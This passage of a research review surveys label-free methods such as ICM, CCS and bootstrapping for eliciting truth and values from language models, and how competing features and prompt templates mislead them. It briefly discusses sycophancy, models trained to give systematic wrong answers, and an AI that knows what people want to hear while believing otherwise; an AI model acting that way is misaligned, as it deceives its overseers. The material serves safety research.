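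Other researchers later used ICM for tasks where the right answer is a matter of moral opinion. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, tests it on four open models. On 2,024 everyday judgments, such as whether it's polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels agreed with the dataset's at least 81% of the time for every model. ICM did worse when the models had to say which of two situations was more pleasant, where Llama 3.1 8B only went from 52% to 60%. The labels in these datasets come from crowdworkers, so a high score means that a model can reproduce their views, which is different from solving a mathematics problem.

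### Errors that follow a pattern

Wen and colleagues tested whether ICM's search matters or whether models simply tolerate bad labels, in which case any set that was right often enough would do as well as golden labels. They made sets with the same accuracy as ICM's but with randomly scattered errors, then used both kinds of set as examples in prompts. ICM's labels always gave substantially better results.

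*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026), which shares an author with the original ICM paper, repeated the test on opinion surveys. It used ICM to predict how people in a given country or political party would answer, then gave the model those labels as examples for new questions. On two survey datasets, ICM's labels beat equally accurate but less coherent ones by about 8 points. On the dataset covering 13 countries, the model did no better with the less coherent labels than with no examples. It scored 71.7% with ICM's labels and 71.2% with the real survey answers.

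The likely explanation is that random errors make the concept harder to learn, while ICM's errors follow a pattern the model can learn from. Wen and colleagues similarly suspect that the labels fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, a coherent but mistaken set of labels would be dangerous, because the model would learn the mistake just as easily. The test doesn't show which half of the score accounts for the difference, because random errors also tend to break the consistency rule.

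Coherent labels aren't enough for every model, either. Mahbub and colleagues ran six base models with the same settings. The smallest, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of four datasets.

The starting labels mattered less than one might expect. Wen and colleagues ran the search on TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter model, starting from labels that were all correct, all random or all wrong. Random labels led to about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation between runs, while wrong labels led to a moderate drop. They attribute this robustness to the search's ability to revisit and correct early labels.

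That result also distinguishes ICM from CCS, whose loss is the same for a good set of answers and its exact opposite. A search that starts with eight wrong labels could easily settle on the opposite of the truth, but this one evidently didn't. The wording of ICM's prompt gives the model a basis for favoring one set of labels over its opposite, so nobody has to decide afterwards which side means "true".

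### Simpler methods do nearly as well

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM mattered. They used the same datasets and base models, and measured how much of the gap between a model without examples and the same model with golden labels each method closed.

The crudest method was to put a few examples with random labels into the prompt. On GSM8K, four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 points to roughly 61%, closing around three-fifths of the gap to the 68% or so reached with 16 golden-labeled examples. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example came within a point of prompting with golden labels. Across the datasets, random labels closed 53–93% of the gap. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so the model must be learning something else from the examples,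 such as the kind of task and the form of the answer.

Most of the remaining gap closed with bootstrapping, which means using a model's predictions from one round as examples in the next. It works as follows:

1. The base model labels a random batch of examples without any help.
2. The program puts eight of these predictions into a prompt, half of them true and half false, and the model labels a new batch.
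3. The program draws on the new predictions to build a longer prompt, with 128 examples, and the model answers the test questions.

Shrivastava and colleagues combined this with the consistency rule. In mathematics, for example, the program finds the solution to each problem that the model rates most likely to be true. If the model rates that solution more likely true than false, the program marks it and any others that reach the same answer as true, and marks the rest false. The combination closed 83–100% of the gap in prompting and 91–99% in fine-tuning. Selecting only the model's most confident predictions for the next round added little.

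ICM's figures in this comparison came from the original paper, because Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce them with the published code. The prompts also differed slightly, so small differences between the methods mean little. The difference in computing time is much clearer. Every time ICM considers a label, it rechecks all the labels already in the set, so labelling 256 examples takes at least about 33,000 runs of the model, and doubling the number of examples quadruples the work. With the 70-billion-parameter model, 256 examples took hours on four high-end processors. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

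These results cast doubt on the need for ICM's elaborate search. In a comment under the forum post by Wen and colleagues, a researcher mentoring the follow-up work reported becoming "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". But bootstrapping still involves mutual predictability. Each new label is the one the model finds most likely given earlier labels, so the set tends to become more predictable even though no program computes a score for it. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, treat bootstrapping and ICM as related forms of a single procedure.

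The fine-tuning variant of ICM is further evidence that the search is unnecessary. It has no overall score, no temperature and no step at which it can reject a label. The model labels everything, learns from the labels and labels everything again, with repairs in between. This closely resembles bootstrapping with a consistency rule, and Wen and colleagues used it for their largest experiment.

If random labels can close more than half the gap, then much of the benefit of golden labels on these datasets comes from demonstrating the task, and matching golden labels is a smaller achievement than it sounds. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that closing most of the gap is "not a very high bar".

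The golden-label baseline also depends on how many labels it uses. GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues raised the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels improved by around 10 points. The simple label-free methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy, probably because a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, which its own labels can't do. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this size, but Wen and colleagues found in an experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet that 5,000 high-quality human labels beat ICM on average.

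Label-free methods can still be useful, since the interesting cases are those in which nobody can supply 30,000 correct labels, or even 2,000. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect the simple techniques to work in those cases, because a widespread human error can be as consistent and as prominent in the model as the truth. ICM's good results on TruthfulQA are some evidence against this worry, because the benchmark's questions invite such errors. However, people already know the right answers to those questions, and the training text may well include corrections along with the misconceptions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, warn that where people don't have the right answers, a method that had passed benchmarks like GSM8K could fail without anyone noticing.

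## Naming the concept, and what happens when another feature is more salient

In the toy example about lying and hacking, the single word "harmless" determined whether the result was the sensible labels or the same labels reversed. People can write such a word without judging any cases, so if one word were always enough, specification would be a small part of supervision. One word does seem to be enough in some experiments, but in others the methods returned labels for a feature nobody had asked about, because that feature was more salient, meaning more prominent in the model's representation of the data.

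### One sentence and 5,000 comparisons

The best evidence that a short description can be enough is an assistant that Wen and colleagues trained from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. They made the same claim about each of 5,000 pairs of responses: "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". The fine-tuning variant of ICM labelled these claims, and they trained a reward model on the labels. They then trained the assistant against that reward model using reinforcement learning, with 250,000 attempts at tasks in mathematics, coding and following instructions. For comparison, they trained a second reward model and assistant using human labels of the quality that Anthropic uses in production.

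A separate production reward model, which Anthropic built from Claude 4 Opus, scored both assistants' answers to the prompts in RewardBench, a public test for reward models. The two assistants scored equally well on average. The one trained without labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were better. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat prompts.

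Anthropic's reward model, rather than people, compared the two assistants, so the result shows agreement with that model. The reward model probably learned from labels much like those used to train the human-supervised assistant, which should have favoured that assistant. But the reward model and both assistants come from the same family of models, so the reward model could miss errors that the assistants make.

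Wen and colleagues also tested the reward models directly on RewardBench, which measures how often a model prefers the better of two answers. With 5,000 comparisons, ICM's average accuracy was 69% using Claude 3.5 Haiku and 79% using Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% with Haiku and 6% with Sonnet. Against 5,000 human labels, it was slightly ahead with Haiku but behind with Sonnet. On two difficult parts of the test, covering hard chat prompts and mathematics, most of the reward models were close to guessing, but Sonnet with 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Sonnet evidently learned something from those labels that it didn't get from the sentence and its own knowledge.

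The sentence also leaves the relative weighting of "more helpful, harmless, and honest" to the model. This weighting matters when someone asks for risky information, because helpfulness and harmlessness then conflict. A developer who is happy with the base model's balance can keep the sentence as it is, but one who wants a different balance has to write more and then check whether the labels change accordingly.

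### Moral concepts

Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to several moral concepts, naming each one in a claim at the end of the prompt. After a description of an action, the claim might be "What I did was clearly wrong". After an excuse for neglecting a duty, it might be "This Response is a reasonable exemption". With Llama 3.1 8B, ICM raised accuracy on everyday right and wrong from 65% to 86%, and on duties and justice from about 58% to 80%.

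The gains were smallest on the utilitarian items, which Alizadeh and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The wording may also have contributed, because their sample prompt contains a question about which of two statements is "more useful", followed by a claim that one is "more pleasant". In one statement, a little brother giggles through a game of hide-and-seek, and in the other, the game tires him out enough to nap without whining. The giggling sounds more pleasant, but the nap is arguably more useful.

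They also tested whether models affirm human rights equally for different groups, using 8,094 combinations of a right and a group. Base models made errors in 12.0% of cases, chat models in 9.9% and ICM in 4.1%. All the methods did better when the statements said people "should have" a right rather than "have" it. This small edit changes the concept, since many people lack rights they should have. ICM's low error rate is hard to interpret because the test rewards affirming the rights. A method that answered "True" to everything would do very well, and ICM can fail by giving every example the same label.

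In a comment on the forum post by Wen and colleagues, a person who had replicated ICM wrote that much of its success seemed to come from the consistency rule and from "semantic anchors", the words that name the concept for each dataset. The commenter also ran the method on a collection of moral dilemmas and periodically asked the system to explain its labels. According to these explanations, it had come to separate options involving restraint and self-care from those involving assertive, duty-bound risk-taking. That distinction is coherent, but it isn't the one between right and wrong. This evidence is informal, and a model's account of its own labels may be inaccurate.

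### A preference that the words don't convey

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make their method, ICM, fail. They imagined a person who loves poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated pairs of poems, and the researchers made sure that exactly one poem in each pair contained the word "sun". That poem was always the right answer, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, did no better than guessing.

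This failure occurred because the model associates "better" with something other than mentioning the sun, and the unlabelled poems couldn't correct that. The concept wasn't too difficult, since a base model can surely detect whether a poem mentions the sun, and a prompt that asked about it would probably have solved the task. Labels could have corrected the model, because someone who saw which poem won in a few dozen pairs might well have spotted the pattern. A label-free method requires people to put what they want into words, which is harder for tastes and values that they recognise only when they see examples.

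Unlabelled examples can help a model understand a request. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt make the task's concept more salient, even when their labels are random. But this helps only if the examples and wording already point to that concept. For example, more pairs of poems would make it clearer that the task is to compare poems, without giving the model any reason to consider the sun.

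### Random words and Alice's opinion

A clear name may still not be enough if the data contain a more prominent feature. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding irrelevant material to film reviews. The model was Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), and the task was to tell whether a review was positive or negative. CCS, PCA and k-means (a standard clustering method) all did well on the ordinary prompts.

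The researchers then added a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts largely by the random word. CCS's results varied with its random starting weights, and many of its 50 probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Like the imagined probe for digits, these probes must have combined the random word with "positive" or "negative".

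Random words at the end of a review are unrealistic, so the researchers next tried an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and stated after each review whether Alice thought it was positive. It then asked, "What do you think?" Alice's opinions were random. All three methods predicted her opinions accurately but failed to classify the reviews. A probe trained on labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations also contained the right answer, but it wasn't the most prominent feature.

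One might infer that the methods had found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that a much simpler feature would explain the results equally well. The word "positive" or "negative" appears once in Alice's opinion and again at the end of the text, and the methods might only have detected whether the two words matched:

| Alice's opinion | End of the text | Do the words match? |
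|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Yes |
| Positive | Negative | No |
| Negative | Positive | No |
| Negative | Negative | Yes |

Exactly one text in each pair contains a match, and it is always the one that agrees with Alice. A probe that detected matching words would therefore satisfy the CCS rule and reproduce Alice's opinions without representing anybody's beliefs. The methods got the reviews wrong whichever feature they detected, but this possibility makes the experiment weaker evidence about simulated minds than it first appears.

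Another experiment avoids the repeated word. Alice sorts texts by topic, and the prompt explains that she dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. The prompt doesn't give her opinion on the final text, so a method could predict her answer only by applying the explanation. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers on texts about companies, while getting most other topics right. PCA and k-means mostly gave the real topic. This result is debatable too, because the texts ended with a report of what Alice says, and when the topic is a company, the true report is that she names the wrong one. Some of the probes may have detected whether this report was true, which the researchers hadn't meant to ask.

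### Asking for one concept and getting another

Canavan and colleagues tested the same problem with a wider range of methods and more natural distractions. They gave each method unlabelled examples of the target task, labelled examples of a much easier task, or both. The methods could not use any information about which distracting features were present. In these tests, Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, had to answer without writing out its reasoning first.

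Some of the methods only prompted the model, by asking it directly, adding examples with random labels, or bootstrapping. Others trained probes, using CCS, PCA or labels from the easy task. Canavan and colleagues also combined up to 256 weak probes into ensembles, hoping that some would find the right concept. They didn't run ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model, so bootstrapping, which had matched ICM's accuracy in earlier work, is the closest substitute.

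In the mathematics tests, the model was given a correct and an incorrect solution and had to judge whether the first was "more correct". The researchers added a distracting feature to one solution at random. To test sycophancy (agreeing with somebody instead of judging the answer), they included a sentence in the prompt stating that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions. In the other tests, one solution had extra punctuation or was in a different tense.

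They also used two datasets in which each text has two properties that can be named in a prompt. LIAR contains political statements from a fact-checking website, and the prompt described a statement as either "factually correct" or "politically left-wing". Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, and the prompt described a comment as either "toxic" or "sexually explicit".

| Requested concept | Competing feature | Result |
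|---|---|---|
| More correct solution | A professor's agreement | Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy |
| More correct solution | Extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| More correct solution | Past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Factual correctness | Political leaning | All methods except the PCA ensembles followed political leaning more closely |
| Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | All methods except bootstrapping followed toxicity about as closely or more closely |

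On LIAR, changing the concept named in the prompt had little effect on the labels. Every method's labels matched political leaning when the prompt specified that concept, and nearly every method's labels still did when it specified factual correctness instead. Canavan and colleagues stress that the prompt had clearly stated the desired concept. The exceptions weren't dependable, since the PCA ensembles that resisted the distracting feature on LIAR did not resist the one on Civil Comments.

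Some of these failures have milder explanations. A professor's opinion is reasonable evidence about a mathematics problem, and a small model that can't write out its working might reasonably rely on it. The professor was correct only half the time, but the model had no way to detect this. Checking a politician's claim often requires obscure facts that an 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned, and no method could extract facts the model lacks. Missing knowledge is a less convincing explanation for Civil Comments, because recognising sexually explicit language takes little specialised knowledge.

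People can sometimes remove a known distraction without knowing the right answers. Someone who can't check political claims could still notice that the labels follow party lines, and could choose statements from one party only. The LIAR experiment also suggests a test that needs no human labels. People could ask the model to label the same statements for two different concepts and see whether the labels change. If they barely change, at least one set is probably wrong. A change would be weaker evidence that the labels are right, because they could respond to the request and still follow the wrong feature.

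People can't remove distractions they haven't thought of, and Canavan and colleagues are most worried about features that people can't detect. They also tried Laurito and colleagues' method of adjusting activations to suppress distracting features, but it made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA in the professor test.

### Why a character's beliefs pass the same tests

Somebody's opinion of what is true may be the most troublesome competitor to truth. A person who believes that the Earth is flat also rejects the claim that it's round, so a flat-earther's verdicts fit the CCS rule as well as correct verdicts do. The flat-earther's verdicts would also do well on ICM's score, since anyone who knows that a set of labels came from a flat-earther can predict many of them from the rest.

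Representing such opinions would help a language model predict its training text, because people with all sorts of beliefs wrote it. Farquhar and colleagues mention political groups, superstitions, cultures and famous people as examples. Burns has suggested that only a few features would resemble truth closely enough to be confused with it, so people could list them and work out which represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because models can represent a great many features.

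More recent experiments give conflicting answers about whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used labels to train a probe for factual answers in Gemma 3 27B. Some training prompts told the model to give the opposite of every real answer, so that the probe would have to track facts rather than whichever answer the prompt called for. The researchers then showed the model a scripted conversation in which it described the spiritual powers of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The probe still separated right from wrong answers on general questions, but its classifications reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. In a scripted debate about whether language models are conscious, they switched back and forth depending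 on which side the model was playing.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried CCS, which usually did better than chance without a conversation. After a long conversation, it usually did worse than chance on questions related to the conversation and wasn't reliable even on general questions. The changes seem to depend on the model playing a role, because putting a science-fiction story in the prompt had a much weaker effect on the probe trained with labels.

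By contrast, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that role-play usually leaves a model's representation of truth almost unchanged. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and trained probes on labelled true and false statements. On a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one, fine-tuning the model on a character's answers moved the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the fine-tuned model stood by these beliefs 14% of the time.

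More intensive training had a larger effect. Training a model on a written description of a character's outlook moved the false beliefs by 0.124. Training on narrowly harmful data, which can make a model misbehave much more broadly, moved false statements by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds, not whether the model treats it as true.

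The two studies used different models and measured different things. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether right answers scored above wrong ones on the conversation's topic, while Sturgeon and colleagues measured how far false statements moved towards the true end of the scale. The disagreement matters less for label-free methods than it might seem. If Sturgeon and colleagues are right, a model playing Darwin still contains a representation of the facts, and people with labels can find it. A method without labels also needs that representation to be more salient than Darwin's opinions.

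### Whether stronger models would solve the problem

Optimists can reply that these are failures of weak models, and that a better model would understand what "factually correct" means and represent it more prominently. ICM does improve with better models. Its reward models gained about 10 points on RewardBench when Wen and colleagues switched from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude 4 Sonnet. On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than golden labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but about as well with the 70-billion one. Alizadeh and colleagues found a similar improvement of about 12 points on moral judgements, although two much smaller models from other developers did about as well as the larger Llama.

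However, none of these tests included a strong competing feature. They show that larger models are better at applying a concept, but not that they are better at choosing it over another. The salience tests by Canavan and colleagues can't show this either, because they used only the 8-billion-parameter model.

Where researchers have compared models on data with a competing feature, size hasn't helped much. In the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, a single statement of Alice's opinion misled the methods on both Chinchilla and the 11-billion-parameter T5. With a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times to mislead them. That extra training used examples with known answers, so it does little to help anyone avoid labels.

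Larger models may be more easily affected. When Lampinen and colleagues repeated their conversations with smaller versions of Gemma, the reversals were somewhat weaker with 12 billion parameters, and there was little change with 4 billion. They connect this to a broader pattern in which larger models adapt more readily to the prompt. This adaptability helps a model both understand requests and take on roles.

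Better models are more likely to help methods that use the model's answers than methods that search its activations. A model that understands the question better should give bootstrapping and ICM better probabilities. Such a model helps PCA only if the largest differences between the two halves of the pairs also change.

A stronger model doesn't help either kind of method much if it also gets better at representing the competing feature. Commenting on the forum post by Wen and colleagues, one researcher said the method's value for finding out what a model believes would depend on cases where the AI "knows very well what the humans want to hear" and believes something else. A more capable model should be better at judging the truth, but also at predicting which answer would please people.

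## Prompt templates and how much they change the result

Whoever writes a prompt template has to choose the word that names the concept, the headings ("Question", "Claim"), the sentence that leads up to the answer, the answer words and the spacing. Some of these choices change the question, so a method should respond to them. Others should make no difference but can still change a model's accuracy by many points.

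### Edits that change the question

In the mathematics task about Arnel's pencils, the text ends "I think this Claim is" and the model supplies True or False. People could edit that template in several ways:

| Edit | Should the right answer change? |
|---|---|
| Write "CLAIM" for "Claim" | No |
| Ask "Is this claim true?" and use Yes and No | No |
| Write "Most pupils think this Claim is" | Yes, because the question is now about pupils' opinions |
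| Add "Judge only the final number" | Yes, for solutions that reach 5 through a mistake |
| Add "Check every step" | It depends on what the original wording covered |

The last edit is the hardest to classify. The golden labels for this dataset require correct steps as well as a correct result, so the edit brings the template closer to the labels. Whether it counts as a paraphrase or a new question depends on whether the reader thinks the original wording covered the steps or only the result.

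*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) tests clearly harmless edits, such as "ANSWERS" for "Answers", a doubled colon, or "A)" for "A.". In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025), Kim, Choi and colleagues changed what the prompts emphasized. In one experiment, a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and each prompt stressed support, conflict or missing information. They argue that researchers should measure the direction in which a prompt moves the answers as well as the amount. If a prompt that stresses conflict produces more verdicts of "contradiction", the model has at least responded to the prompt's meaning, whereas a shift caused by a doubled colon is a response to formatting alone.

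### How a template enters the result

A language model's activations at any point in a text depend on all the tokens before that point, including the template's. CCS uses these activations, and ICM uses the answer probabilities that the model computes from them, so the template affects both methods.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measured the effect of prompt templates on 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. It put multiple-choice questions into 12 templates with the same meaning. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the activations for two such prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. In another test, typing errors moved the activations most, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation. Replacing words with synonyms moved them least, although it is the most likely of the three to change the meaning. A typing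 error can break a word into quite different tokens, while a paraphrase keeps most of the tokens.

Liu and Chu connect activations to probabilities with an approximate upper bound:

$$|\Delta \log \pi| \lesssim \|\nabla_h \log \pi\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of the answer, $\Delta h$ is the difference between the two prompts' activations, and the gradient $\nabla_h \log \pi$ measures how strongly the log-probability responds to small changes in the activations. Even when the bound is large, the probability may not change much, because the activations may move in a direction that doesn't affect the answer. But when Liu and Chu forced the two sets of activations to match at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to the wording, which suggests that the distance between activations matters.

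They also found that, in all but two models, the template explained more of the variation in the correct answer's raw score than the question did. The template's effect on the model's choice is smaller than this suggests, because choosing between "True" and "False" depends on the difference between their scores, which stays the same if a template raises both equally.

A space at the end of a prompt can also change the result. Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that the prompts in ICM's published code ended with one. Llama models usually treat a word and the space before it as one token, so in training text a separate space token mostly comes before a number. A model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but if a space is added at the end, it continues with "1300KM from Spain". Removing the space from the ICM prompts raised accuracy slightly for prompts without examples, and by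 more for prompts with randomly labeled examples.

People could detect the fault without knowing any correct answers, because the model's most likely next tokens were mostly numbers when they should have been words. They can run this kind of check on questions they can't answer. They can use it to find malformed templates, but not to confirm that a well-formed template contains the right question.

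### What examples with random labels add

Examples in the prompt can specify part of the task even when their labels are random. Four such examples raised accuracy by about 13 points on TruthfulQA, an even larger gain than on GSM8K. On GSM8K, the model with these examples was still about 7 points less accurate than with golden labels.

On the task of guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, examples with random labels made accuracy significantly worse than using no examples. The model already scored about 75% without examples, so it could probably already do the task, and the random labels may only have interfered.

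Shrivastava and colleagues' 75% without examples compares with about 65% reported earlier by Wen and colleagues for the same dataset. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that the prompt format accounts for part of the difference. With golden-labelled examples, Wen's team reported about 80% and Shrivastava's about 78%, so a label-free method had a gap of 15 points to close in the first setup and 3 in the second. A poor template lowers the starting score, and a method that merely makes up for the template can then appear to have elicited a lot of knowledge.

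### How sensitive current models are

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing how much prompts can change results. One team found that accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. Another found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, with the worst scoring 9.38%. In tests of 20 models on 39 tasks, paraphrasing the prompts changed the models' ranking.

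These studies date from 2024, and the largest gaps describe worst cases. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) report a more typical spread for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a newer but small model. They used between 4 and 15 templates for each of 11 datasets and scored the answers by F1, a measure out of 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Scores for the middle half of the templates spanned 13.5 points on average, and more than 15 points on five of the datasets.

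These results don't show how much the strongest models of late 2026 vary, and those models may vary much less. But the models tested that had been trained to follow instructions still did worse when a valid instruction used unfamiliar phrasing, so that training evidently didn't remove the problem. Label-free methods often start from base models, which haven't had that training.

### How much label-free methods vary

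Burns and colleagues used between 8 and 13 templates per dataset, 9 on average. For each model and dataset, they calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across templates, then averaged the results.

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across templates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Calibrated output | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Probe trained on labels | 83.7 | 2.4 |

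CCS was about half as sensitive to the template as the model's output. Part of this advantage comes from the set-up. The researchers trained each CCS probe on all of a dataset's templates together, but the model's output had no such training. They also centred the activations separately for each template, which removes any shift that a template causes equally across all texts. Because they kept the better of the two ways to assign "true" and "false", CCS could never score below 50%, while the model's output could.

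Their templates were different wordings of the same task. Farquhar and colleagues made a larger change in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, where they gave Chinchilla questions and answers from TruthfulQA in three templates. The default template asked whether the answer was true or false. The "literal" template began with an instruction to read each question literally and as a question about the real world, research it carefully, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless certain. The "Professor Smith" template presented the same instruction as one given to a professor. The researchers took this text from the original TruthfulQA paper to test a prompt people might really use.

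CCS, PCA and k-means all had poor accuracy with the default template and did better with the other two templates, especially PCA and k-means. Results on the two T5 models were less systematic. The original T5 mostly performed close to chance with every template, so any effect of the template would be hard to see. On the version trained to follow instructions, k-means did clearly better with the Professor Smith template.

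Farquhar and colleagues conclude that nobody has a principled way to choose a template, even though the choice has a large effect on the outcome. With labels, people could try several templates and keep the most accurate. Without labels, they might ask a model to choose, but *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can write variations of a prompt but can't tell which will work best. Stability might help people choose, since *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variations, finds a link between a prompt's average performance and its stability, although a stable template can still be consistently wrong.

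### Whether "read literally" should be irrelevant

Farquhar and colleagues count the instruction to read literally among the "irrelevant aspects of a prompt". They argue that if the methods were detecting knowledge, the instruction wouldn't change the result.

This claim is too strong. Suppose a question asks what happens to people who break a mirror, and the proposed answer is seven years of bad luck. The answer is right about folklore but wrong about the world, and TruthfulQA scores it as wrong. The default template allows both readings, while the literal template specifies the one the golden labels use. Even a perfect method could therefore become more accurate with the added instruction. The instruction belongs with "Check every step" in the table of edits, not with the doubled colon.

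Other parts of the instruction are less clearly relevant. Being careful doesn't change which claims are true, and "I have no comment" isn't an option when the text already ends with "True" or "False".

Laurito and colleagues ran the same three templates on another model, Mistral-7B, with CommonClaim, a dataset that also contains many common misconceptions. Their results help to show what the instruction does:

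| Accuracy (%) | Default | Literal | Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on labels | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |

The probe trained on labels did equally well with all three templates, so the activations contained the wanted distinction even under the default template. The instruction seems to have made it more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues are right that the label-free methods missed a distinction that was present, but the instruction also served a legitimate purpose by indicating which of several available distinctions people wanted.

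Laurito and colleagues suggest that such prompts lead the model to simulate someone knowledgeable. That may be part of it, but PCA gained just as much from the literal template, which mentions no professor. Neither experiment included an equally long instruction about something unrelated, such as page layout. If that had helped as much, the benefit couldn't have come from what the prompts mean.

### Calibration and averaging

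Calibration corrects a template that makes one answer word more likely regardless of the question. If $l_+$ and $l_-$ are the model's raw scores for the two answers, it would normally choose the first when $l_+ > l_-$. Burns and colleagues instead required

$$l_+ > l_- + \gamma$$

and set $\gamma$ so that each answer came up half the time. This raised mean accuracy by 4.4 points but reduced the standard deviation across templates only from 6.9 to 6.1, so most of the sensitivity wasn't a constant preference for one word.

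The method needs no individual labels, but it assumes that people know the overall proportion of each answer. Suppose 80 of 100 statements are true and the model ranks every true statement above every false one. If the method has to label half the statements true and half false, it marks 30 true statements as false, and accuracy drops to 70%. The researchers had used labels to balance their datasets, so they knew that an even split was right.

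Averaging over templates can mean several things. Averaging the accuracy figures, as Burns and colleagues did, keeps one lucky template from making a method look better than it is, but doesn't make the answers themselves more accurate. Training a probe on several templates at once might improve the answers, but Farquhar and colleagues found no major effect compared with training on a single template. Averaging a probe's scores for different wordings of the same statement looks more useful. EleutherAI, a research organisation that worked on a successor to CCS, reports that combining scores across paraphrases and across the two halves of each contrast pair had a large effect on performance. This helps when different wordings cause different mistakes, but it doesn't remove a misreading that every template causes.

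### Training for agreement

EleutherAI's method, VINC-S, makes agreement between paraphrases part of the search. It starts from groups of statements with nearly identical meanings and penalises a probe whose scores vary within a group:

$$L_{\text{invariance}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}_j(s_{ij}^+) + \mathrm{Var}_j(s_{ij}^-)\right]$$

Here $s_{ij}^+$ is the score for wording $j$ of statement $i$, and $s_{ij}^-$ is the score for its negation. A probe that gave everything the same score would receive no penalty, so the method also rewards large differences in score between statements and opposite scores for a statement and its negation. It can also use labels if they are available.

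The team tested it on models fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder ones with Bob. Averaged over all layers, the best settings had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for the PCA-like method they started from. The term for paraphrases helped slightly at most, and the team calls the experimental side of the project largely unsuccessful.

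Like the CCS rule, agreement between paraphrases also can't separate the truth from a flat-earther's consistent opinions.

Flip-Flop Consistency, by Hejabi and colleagues, changes the model itself. It works as follows:

1. The model answers each question in every template.
2. If more than half the templates give the same answer, that answer becomes the training label. Otherwise, the program skips the question.
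3. Training makes the majority answer more likely in all the templates. It also pulls the less confident and dissenting templates towards those that gave the majority answer most confidently.

For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the chance that two templates gave the same answer rose by 11.6 points on average, and mean F1 rose by 8.9 points. On four datasets, the researchers also trained with some templates and tested with others, and the improvement mostly carried over to the templates not used in training.

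The method assumes that the majority is usually right, but that assumption failed on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Agreement rose from 85% to 87% while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. Both changes were larger for a Llama model, whose agreement rose from 59% to 65% while its F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8. Someone without labels would have seen only the rise in agreement. Hejabi and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose which version of the trained model to keep, so the procedure wasn't entirely label-free.

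### Normalising clusters separately

Laurito and colleagues deal with features that differ between texts, such as the random words "Banana" and "Shed". They average the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair, which should cancel out whatever depends on the answer, and cluster the pairs by what remains. They then centre and rescale the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts within each cluster, whereas CCS does this for the whole dataset at once.

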